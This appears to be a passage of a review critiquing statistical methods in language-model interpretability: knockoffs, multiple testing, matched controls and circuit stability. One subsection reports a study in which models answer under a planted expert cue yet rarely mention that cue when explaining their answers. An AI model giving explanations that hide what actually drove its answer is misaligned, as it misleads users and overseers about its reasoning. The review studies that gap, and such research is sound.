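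### Knockoffs for SAE features

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for circuits among the tools statisticians could still develop. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies an existing method, called knockoffs, to SAE features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the labels, that has the same relationships to the other features as the original. It shows how important a useless feature with those relationships would appear.

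The experiment looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M:

1. Run 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews through the model and record 32,768 SAE features in one layer. Keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Estimate the means and covariances of these features, and use a normal distribution to generate one random knockoff for each.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.
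4. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute size of its weight minus the absolute size of its knockoff's weight.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and select the features with W ≥ t.

A useless feature's weight is as likely to be smaller than its knockoff's as larger, so the number of large negative values of W estimates how many useless features have large positive values. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

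This guarantee depends on generating the knockoffs from the right distribution. Enkhbayar says in the introduction that the method doesn't assume normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that it uses a normal approximation. SAE features are far from normal. The ten with the highest W were active on between 5 and 74 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest, whereas a normal variable is almost never exactly zero. A feature that is zero on 95 per cent of sentences therefore has a very different distribution from its knockoff, even if their means and covariances match. As a result, W may not be symmetric for useless features, and the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10 per cent.

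Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10 per cent limit would apply to the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies, not to any particular list. The method therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false. The knockoffs are also random, and the paper reports a single draw, so another draw might select somewhat different features.

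Enkhbayar also concludes that the 383 rejected features are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a feature adds information about the label beyond the other 511. If two near-duplicate features both track sentiment closely, the test may reject both because each adds little information beyond the other.

As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. But the features were selected using W, so this comparison is circular. Selecting the top quarter of values from pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

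More importantly for choosing intervention targets, the analysis uses the sentences' labels but never the model's output. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, W therefore measures only association, and the 129 features are still just candidates for ablation or patching.

### Searches that leave no list of p-values

These corrections require a complete list of tests, or at least a search that researchers can repeat exactly. Much of the searching in interpretability provides neither. Suppose a researcher studies one head, with no candidate pool at all, but tries four output measures, three ways of corrupting the prompt and both directions of patching. If the head has no role and the 24 analyses are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is

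1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap, but readers can't estimate it if a paper reports only the best analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that a single reported analysis can be one of many that the researcher could have run.

Searching many candidates can produce false discoveries even if the researcher runs only one test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the argument, known as the garden of forking paths, that a p-value can be invalid if the researcher chose the test after seeing the data. For example, a researcher might plot steering success by layer, notice a peak at layer 14 and then test only that layer. They have still searched every layer, even though they calculated only one p-value.

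*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter for IOI in GPT-2 small. The study varied the circuit discovery method, type of ablation, corrupted prompts, output measure, size threshold, prompt variant and random sample of prompts, taking all settings from published software. A fixed program then described each circuit by whether early, middle or late layers dominated and how widely it was spread. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and two of these circuits chosen at random had different descriptions 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common description, a widely spread circuit dominated by early layers, applied to 41.1 per cent of the circuits. The next, a small circuit dominated by late layers, applied to 28.5 per cent.

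Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About 18 per cent of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and those descriptions differ in size regardless of which layers are involved. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers dominated, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The choice of settings still matters, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The study covers one small model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from a single output measure.

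Using the same sample of prompts throughout would have lowered the 73.2 per cent by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same output measure would have lowered it by 13.8. Testing on held-out prompts would therefore reveal very little of the disagreement here. Mahale calculates no p-value across the combinations because they are a planned grid, not a random sample of possible analyses. The grid shows how much a conclusion can change, but not how likely it is to be false.

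*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) directly tests a rule for choosing the layer at which to ablate a concept's direction. The chosen layer did better than an alternative in 113 of 134 cases when the same data were used for choosing and testing, and in 112 when separate data were used, so the rule wasn't just fitting noise. But in 3 of 13 models, it didn't beat a randomly placed window of layers of the same width. Only 18.6 per cent of the individual comparisons with random windows reached p < 0.05. Since 5 per cent would do so by chance if the rule never helped, up to about a quarter of those significant results could be false discoveries.

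## Control interventions that match how the target was chosen

A held-out set can confirm that a component has a large effect on a task, but not that the component is specific to that task. Some components matter for almost everything a model does. If a researcher ranks components by how much ablating them damages a behaviour, these general components will rank near the top for nearly any behaviour, and ablating them will do just as much damage on new prompts.

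In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads with a role in five kinds of simple computation, such as arithmetic and adding clock times, in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, ablating head 29 of layer 0 lowered the log-probability of the right answer to arithmetic questions by 0.877 nats, which cuts its probability by more than half. But the ablation lowered it almost as much, by 0.876 nats, on another kind of question. A search that measured only arithmetic would have ranked this head highly, and testing on held-out arithmetic questions would have confirmed the result.

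Suppose a head's effect on a task is g + s, where g is the same for every task and s is specific to this one. If g and s vary independently around zero across heads, with normal distributions and standard deviations σ_g and σ_s, then

expected s = (g + s) × σ_s² / (σ_g² + σ_s²)

With σ_g = 0.3 and σ_s = 0.1, a head with a true effect of 0.80 has an expected specific effect of only 0.08. Testing on more prompts doesn't change this, because 0.80 is already the true effect, not a noisy estimate.

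Subtracting the head's effect on another task removes g. Quirke therefore ranked heads by the damage to performance on one kind of question minus the largest damage to performance on any other kind. By this measure, five-head sets were cleanly selective in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type, but the set for arithmetic in Mistral scored −0.002.

The result of the subtraction depends on the output measure, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the top arithmetic head lowered the log-probability of right answers by 0.170 nats more for arithmetic than for any other kind of question. But when Quirke counted right answers that became wrong, the loss was 9.2 per cent for arithmetic and 10.0 per cent for another kind of question.

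### From loose to strict controls

A matched control is an intervention on other components or directions that resemble the target in every respect except the property the claim is about. The table lists the common kinds, roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Control | What it shares with the target | What could still explain a larger effect for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random components from the whole model | Kind and number | The target is in a layer where any change matters |
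| Random components from the same layers | Also the layer | The target is more active or influential in general |
| Components with similar activity or general importance | Also overall influence | The target carries other information that affects the output |
| Random direction with matching geometry | The typical spread of the model's activations | The fitting procedure tends to find influential directions |
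| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure | Depends on what the scrambling leaves intact |

Some comparisons are looser than these. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied function vectors. A function vector is the sum of a few attention heads' average outputs on prompts for one task. Adding it to the residual stream on a prompt that doesn't specify the task can make the model perform it. They chose the 20 heads with the largest effects, once using prompts with worked examples and once using written instructions. As controls, they built vectors from the heads with the smallest effects and from those with the most negative effects. These vectors did not raise accuracy above its level without any vector, which is expected because their heads were chosen for having little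 or negative effect.

Their other measurements show that this control is a weak test. On prompts based on examples, the median head in Llama-3.2-3B raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.0000004. Heads chosen using examples raised it by 0.0139 on average, and even heads chosen using instructions raised it by 0.0029, thousands of times as much as the median head. Almost any selected head would therefore beat the unimportant ones. Comparing the two selected groups, whose average effects differ by a factor of 4.8, is much more informative about whether a head is specific to one kind of prompt.

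Davidson and colleagues also controlled for the size of the intervention. Adding the example-based and instruction-based vectors together usually improved accuracy more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the larger intervention.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

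Shi and colleagues applied the same idea to whole circuits. They measured how closely a circuit's score matched the full model's, then did the same for 100 circuits made of random paths from the input to the output. The null hypothesis was that the circuit had a less than 90 per cent chance of matching the model better than a random circuit did. To reject this at the 5 per cent level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

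The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits 90 per cent the size of the model. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed against random circuits 30 per cent the size of the model.

These circuits are clearly not random, but that is a modest conclusion about circuits found by search. The best of 1,000 random circuits would almost certainly pass the same test, at least on the same prompts. The reference circuits are the same size as the target but were not selected the same way. A closer match would be a circuit that the same discovery method finds for a different task, or for the same prompts with scrambled answers.

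Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with the full model. In their equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts. Two circuits built into small models by design passed, and all four discovered circuits failed. In their independence test, knocking out the circuit should leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. Of the discovered circuits, only the induction circuit passed. A circuit passes when the test finds no violation, which can also happen because the test lacks power. The paper doesn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

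Knockout damage was a particularly poor basis for comparison. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every edge in the model with its value from the corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. Larger damage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit contains more of the mechanism. The pattern disappeared when activations were set to zero rather than to their values from the corrupted prompt.

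### Attention heads under several controls

Quirke's study tested the same heads in several ways, and the results depended on which claim was being tested. Ablating the selected sets of five heads did more damage than ablating random sets in every combination audited. The selected heads' outputs were also readable, in that a simple classifier could identify the kind of question from them with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. In 441 of 468 checks, the main directions of variation in the activations followed the labels more closely than 95 per cent of scrambled labellings did, compared with about 23 checks expected by chance.

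But random heads from the same layers were at least as readable as the selected ones, so the information is available in many places. The same-layer control was a stricter test of whether the selected heads are special than scrambled labels, which test only whether the heads carry the information at all.

The most demanding claim was that a head carries the requested operation in a form that works in another prompt. In Qwen, ablating one head in layer 0 damaged answers to questions about clock times, and restoring its activation across the prompt repaired about 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then patched the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction.

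Patching in activations from the addition prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, as it would if the patch had transferred the operation. As a control, Quirke patched in activations from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt. This patch couldn't switch the operation, but it raised the log-probability of its source prompt's answer by 1.338 nats. The original patch evidently carried over something more general about the source prompt.

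None of the tested heads showed a clean transfer, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The method may also be too insensitive to detect one. With a known function vector, it raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, the method could override the requested operation in one of three training runs, with a success rate of 0.94 against 0.33 for the best random control. Quirke therefore did not find the evidence the test was looking for, but the failed transfers do not rule out that a head carries the operation.

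### Selected SAE features and random active ones

A random SAE feature is a poor control if it is inactive on the prompts, because setting it to zero changes nothing. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used as controls random features that were active on the test questions. They searched two Gemma 3 models for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They narrowed more than 81,000 candidates to 55 by removing features tied to answer letters, prompt format, option order or topic, and favouring those whose directions point towards the right or wrong answer's logit.

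They then changed one feature at a time in five ways: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The margin in the table is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

| Where they changed the feature | Outcome | Selected | Random active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
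| Question and answer options | Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Last token of the prompt | Average size of the change in margin | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero, so the selected features had more influence in one place and less in another. The filter may explain the result at the last token, because it had removed features tied to letters and format, which may matter most just before the model writes a letter.

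Most of the threefold difference in corrected answers comes from a few prompts where the same feature corrected the answer under several of the five changes. The selected features produced 35 corrections and the random ones 8, but counting each pair of feature and prompt once leaves 14 against 8. Among pairs where the model started with a wrong answer, that is about 0.38 per cent of the selected pairs and 0.29 per cent of the random ones.

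The random features also didn't exactly match the selected ones in how often they were active or how much the interventions changed them. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and several other differences, editing the selected features in the answer options still changed the margin by 0.049 more than editing the random ones. They found no clear difference for edits in the question, or for the two places combined.

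A comparison with features chosen by another method, adapted from a system called HalluSAE, shows why activity matters. At the last token, these features changed the margin by 1.760 on average, over seven times as much as the random ones. But a typical one was active on 58 per cent of inputs, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the selected and random features. Nearly all of them also failed the filter for letters, format and topic, and they were not detectably better at correcting answers. Without information about activity and format, a reader could easily mistake the large effect for evidence that the method had found the cause of the errors.

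### Scrambling the labels

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model uses the cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

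One experiment patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. But patching in activations from a run where the expert named a different option moved them by 0.189. Part of the movement came from misaligned word positions. After correcting the alignment, the two effects differed by −0.0017 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022). Without the second patch for comparison, the original 0.194 would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

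The main experiment looked for a direction that represents which option the expert named:

1. Run each question with the expert naming option X, then with the expert naming another wrong option X′. Record the difference in the residual stream at the end of the question.
2. Use these differences to estimate an effect for each option label. The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their effects, rescaled to length 1.
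3. On new questions, erase the part of the activation along that direction, or replace it with its value from the run with X′.
4. Measure how far the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation move towards what they would be under X′.

The estimated effects explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variance in differences on held-out questions, so the option was easy to recover. One control was a random direction with the same typical geometry as the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure after shuffling the option labels separately for each question.

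The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction gave these results over three draws of the controls. The last column compares the typical amount each edit removed.

| Direction erased | Effect, as a share of changing the cue | Edit size relative to the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real labels | 0.28% | 1 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.17% to 0.22% | 0.83 to 1.04 |
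| Random, with matching geometry | −0.10% to −0.03% | about 1.9 |

The real direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one in all three draws, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. Eftekharizadeh had required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50 per cent, so the result did not meet the criterion.

The last column comes from an audit of edit sizes. Every direction has length 1, but erasing one removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, so edit sizes vary. In this model, the scrambled edits were about as large as the real ones, so larger edits don't explain why the scrambled control did so well. The random edits were larger than the real ones, which makes the real direction's advantage over them more convincing.

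However, the scrambled-label direction is more closely tied to the cue than the paper suggests. Scrambling changes the labels, but the procedure still fits a weighted sum of differences caused by changing the cue. With only two option labels, all these differences would lie along nearly the same line, and scrambling could do little more than reverse the direction. Erasing a direction has the same result whichever way it points, so the control would reproduce nearly the whole effect even if the model used exactly the information claimed.

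The problem is less severe in this experiment because it had up to seven labels, but the audit suggests that it is real. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, changing the cue moved the activation 36 to 39 per cent as far along the scrambled-label direction as along the real one, compared with only 8 to 9 per cent for the random direction.

The failed test therefore shows that much of the effect isn't specific to the pair of options, but some of it may still come from information about the cue. The real direction's effect also exceeded the scrambled direction's by more than the margin of error in two of the three draws. A cleaner control would fit directions to differences between prompts that vary in some irrelevant detail. Either way, the effect is less than a third of one per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

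### The one result that passed

Llama-3.2-1B was also the only model to meet the criterion. Replacing the value along the real direction had an effect of 0.047 per cent, and the scrambled-label direction reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of it. But the scrambled edits were only 36 to 39 per cent as large as the real ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, the control would produce roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the real effect with edits of equal size. The real direction would still have a larger effect, but probably not by enough to meet the criterion.

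The intervention itself causes this imbalance. Replacement moves the activation along the chosen direction by the same distance that changing the cue would, and that distance is naturally greatest for a direction that tracks the cue. A fair comparison would need larger control edits.

The design has another limitation that no control direction can remove. The answer to be explained stays the same, so changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with that answer. The model might respond to the disagreement rather than to the option named. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with both alternative explanations and didn't change the criterion afterwards.

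### Choosing a site by its effect or by what it represents

Eftekharizadeh chose each model's layer by how well the fitted effects predicted the differences on a development set, not by intervention outcomes. Choosing by intervention outcomes on a separate selection set would also have kept the layer search out of the test data.

A result from Llama-3.2-1B shows how testing on new prompts can help. Erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent on the selection questions, with a confidence interval above zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.06 per cent and the interval included zero.

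Testing on a separate set does not remove generic influence, the effect that any edit to a layer would have. Suppose any edit to layer 5 disturbs the output, so the real direction has a true effect of 0.10 there and the control has 0.09. In layer 14, the effects are 0.06 and 0.01. Choosing by the real direction's effect selects layer 5, and a held-out test confirms the 0.10. Choosing by the difference from the control selects layer 14, where the difference is 0.05, compared with 0.01 in layer 5. Both rules use intervention outcomes, but only the second selects for an effect specific to the real direction, which is what the researcher wants to claim.

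The ban on using outcomes is therefore stricter than necessary. A researcher can search by outcome if the control goes through the same search and the final comparison uses new prompts. But the ban is easy to check, and it prevents unreported repeated searches.

It also has a drawback, which Eftekharizadeh acknowledges. Information about a sentence in the prompt is easiest to recover early in the network, before later layers have transformed it, so the rule chose layer 2 or 3 in every model. How easily the information could be recovered there had little to do with how strongly the cue affected behaviour. The cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 63.8 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 29.7 in Llama-3.2-1B, but the fitted effects explained nearly the same share of the variance in both models, 95 and 94 per cent respectively.

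The edit also changed only one token position, so the model could still read the expert's sentence in the prompt while producing the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, the real direction had no detectable effect, which could mean that the explanation doesn't use the cue or that it gets the cue from somewhere else. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could compare the real and control directions at every layer and position on the selection questions, then test the best site on new questions.

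## Whether different selection procedures find the same components

Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model can end up with different lists of components. There are three common reasons:

- **Noisy scores.** Each score is an average over a limited number of prompts, and often an estimate instead of a measurement, so components near the cut-off move in and out of the list. More prompts or a better estimator would bring the lists closer together.
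- **Real differences between prompts.** The model may process two phrasings of a task with different components, so the list depends on the mix of phrasings. More prompts of the same mix make the list stable but hide the difference.
- **Several sets that do the job equally well.** The search returns one of them, and small details decide which. Even exact measurements on unlimited data wouldn't single out one set.

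Most studies of this problem measure agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number in their union. The index falls quickly as sets diverge, so two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges score 72/128, or 0.56. It also depends on the sets' sizes, so a 10-edge circuit contained in a 100-edge one scores only 0.1.

### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with estimates from edge attribution patching.

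These figures describe single prompts, and averaging reduces the noise. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of an edge's mean effect is 5 per cent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 per cent if the two are equal. A strong edge will stay in the circuit despite errors of this size, but many edges near the cut-off have similar scores, so the errors can easily reorder them.

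Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 72 per cent of their edges. The average was 0.790 when they generated new datasets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

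Results from new datasets agreed better than results from bootstrap samples, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size. Different dataset sizes might explain this. The average for paraphrases also leaves out subject-verb agreement, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

Other searches have been more stable. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports indices of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds in twelve combinations of model and task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, reports indices of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits from three sets of prompts in four models. *CircuitKIT* selected whole heads and feedforward blocks, which are easier to rank consistently because there are far fewer of them than edges. But the animacy study selected edges, so edge searches don't always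 produce low overlap.

A circuit can be stable under resampling and still depend on the method used to find it. On the IOI task, *CircuitKIT* found that gradient-based methods recovered heads from the known circuit, while CD-T found a circuit that reproduced the behaviour equally well but contained none of them.

### Changing the settings of the search

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table shows their results for the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG is a version that uses integrated gradients, moving either the inputs or the activations from their corrupted to their clean values. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices in the paper.

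| Estimator | Combined over prompts by | Replacement values | Edges | Shared with first circuit | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average | 28 | 28 | 1 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
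| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at both ends | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |

The third circuit differs from the first in two settings, and the second circuit helps separate their effects. Changing only the replacement values removed 12 edges and added none, so the second circuit lies inside the first and can share at most three edges with the third. That makes the index for the second and third circuits at most 3/23, or 0.13. Switching from the sum to the median therefore accounts for most of the disagreement.

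Circuits with almost no edges in common had nearly the same error, about 0.20. The errors seem to depend more on the replacement values than on the edges, so this similarity may not mean that several circuits do the job equally well. All five circuits that used the corrupted prompt had an error of 0.20, whatever their size. On IOI, the five corresponding circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and all had an error of 0.69. One of them shared a single edge with the IOI comparison circuit, an index of 0.071.

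If circuits with four times as many edges have the same error, the circuits may be contributing very little. A circuit with no edges might also have an error close to 0.20, so one would need to measure that baseline before treating these circuits as equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with several valid circuits but doesn't prove that they exist.

### A less noisy estimator

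Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG itself. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step. With aₖ for the activation and gₖ for the gradient at step k, the scores are

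EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × average of gₖ

CEAP = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The activation contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, giving 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, so it gives credit for the large middle rise even though the gradient there was 0. A second activation that rises by 1 at each step, with a constant gradient of 1/3, contributes 1, and both methods score it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the first contributes less.

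Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks contributions correctly when they are only added together. The proof doesn't cover a whole network, where later layers combine contributions in other ways.

CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts per sentence template, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. A method could achieve perfect overlap by always returning the same edges, so the tests also measured how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. On this measure, CEAP did about as well as EAP-IG, with no consistent advantage.

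Estimator noise therefore explains some of the variation. But if CEAP had found more of the edges that matter, its circuits would presumably be more accurate too. Perhaps several circuits are about equally good, and CEAP just selects among them more consistently.

### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Wu and colleagues analysed templates separately because they found different circuits for different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups.

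They also tried swapping the circuits of two prompts, and these circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.126. The score is the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

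Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the second answer in the wrong direction. But edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires the opposite verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also get a negative score. The circuit clearly fails on the second prompt, but showing that it does harm would require the corrupted prompt's score. The reverse swap worked fairly well despite the low overlap.

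In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. A circuit failed if it reproduced less of the model's behaviour on that variant than the variant's own circuit did, and the gap was larger than the noise in the test. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

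| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93 per cent of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In the sequence completion task, every pair transferred in both directions, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit.

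Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

Searching for a circuit on a mix of tasks can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The circuit they found reproduced 92 per cent of the behaviour on addition and 70 per cent on entity binding, although the circuit found on each task alone failed on the other. Of the edges in the mixed-task circuit, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition and 55 per cent only in the one for entity binding. The search had merged two circuits, and the usual test of how well a circuit reproduces behaviour did not reveal this.

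As a remedy, the researchers grouped prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, though they had set the number of groups in advance. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Several circuits for the same prompts

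Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits. They trained a mask that switches edges of GPT-2 small on or off, so that the remaining edges solve the indirect object identification (IOI) task with all others set to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the right name on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

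The circuits also differed without the penalty. Twenty runs from different random starting points used 6,560 distinct edges in total, and only 20 of these appeared in every run. Twenty circuits can have few edges in common even if each pair overlaps a lot, so the average is more informative. On average, each of the 6,560 edges appeared in about three of the 20 runs. Still, if edges were chosen at random, none would appear in all 20 runs, so the search does favour some edges.

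The number of alternative circuits depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 0.064 when training rewarded only the right answer and 0.340 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution.

A circuit can also solve a task by a method that the full model doesn't use. The smallest IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three edges, which run from the input to the first feedforward block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit chooses the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts, but in the full model, head 10.7 makes the right answer less likely.

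The head probably attends equally to all positions when nothing feeds its queries and keys, and lowers the logit of every name in the prompt. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice, leaving the other name with the higher logit. If so, the three edges are sufficient for the task, but we learn little from them about how GPT-2 normally does it.

Circuits that look different may also share the edges that account for most of their performance. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models copy random word sequences. They ran ACDC three times for each band of word frequency and for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, but edges found for one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits'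 performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected different circuits for the two rules. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed accuracy differences of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

In Mahale's grid of IOI analyses, by contrast, the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, partly because their sizes differed so much. The circuits also agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of this low agreement is uninformative, because the smallest circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. But the largest circuits had an accuracy of about 95 per cent and still made their mistakes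 on mostly different prompts. These circuits aren't fully interchangeable, even though their overall accuracy is similar.

### Hallucination neurons and their neighbours

The same problem affects neurons chosen by a classifier. Cavus and colleagues ran five tests on the hallucination neurons: correlation with other neurons, stability under resampling, agreement between two kinds of classifier, comparison with random neurons, and overlap between datasets and models.

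The neurons predicted false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUC was 0.811 on trivia questions, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. Intervening on the neurons changed accuracy only slightly. Setting the nine trivia neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, suppressing seven neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent.

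Both changes were statistically significant, but the test compared them with the unaltered model, not with random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, a drop more than half as large as the one from the selected neurons. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy to 50.4 per cent.

The choice of neurons was much less certain than their ability to predict. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, the average Jaccard index was 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset, which is below their proposed minimum of 0.7. Random lists drawn from the 348,160 candidates would almost never share a neuron, so the selection is still partly repeatable.

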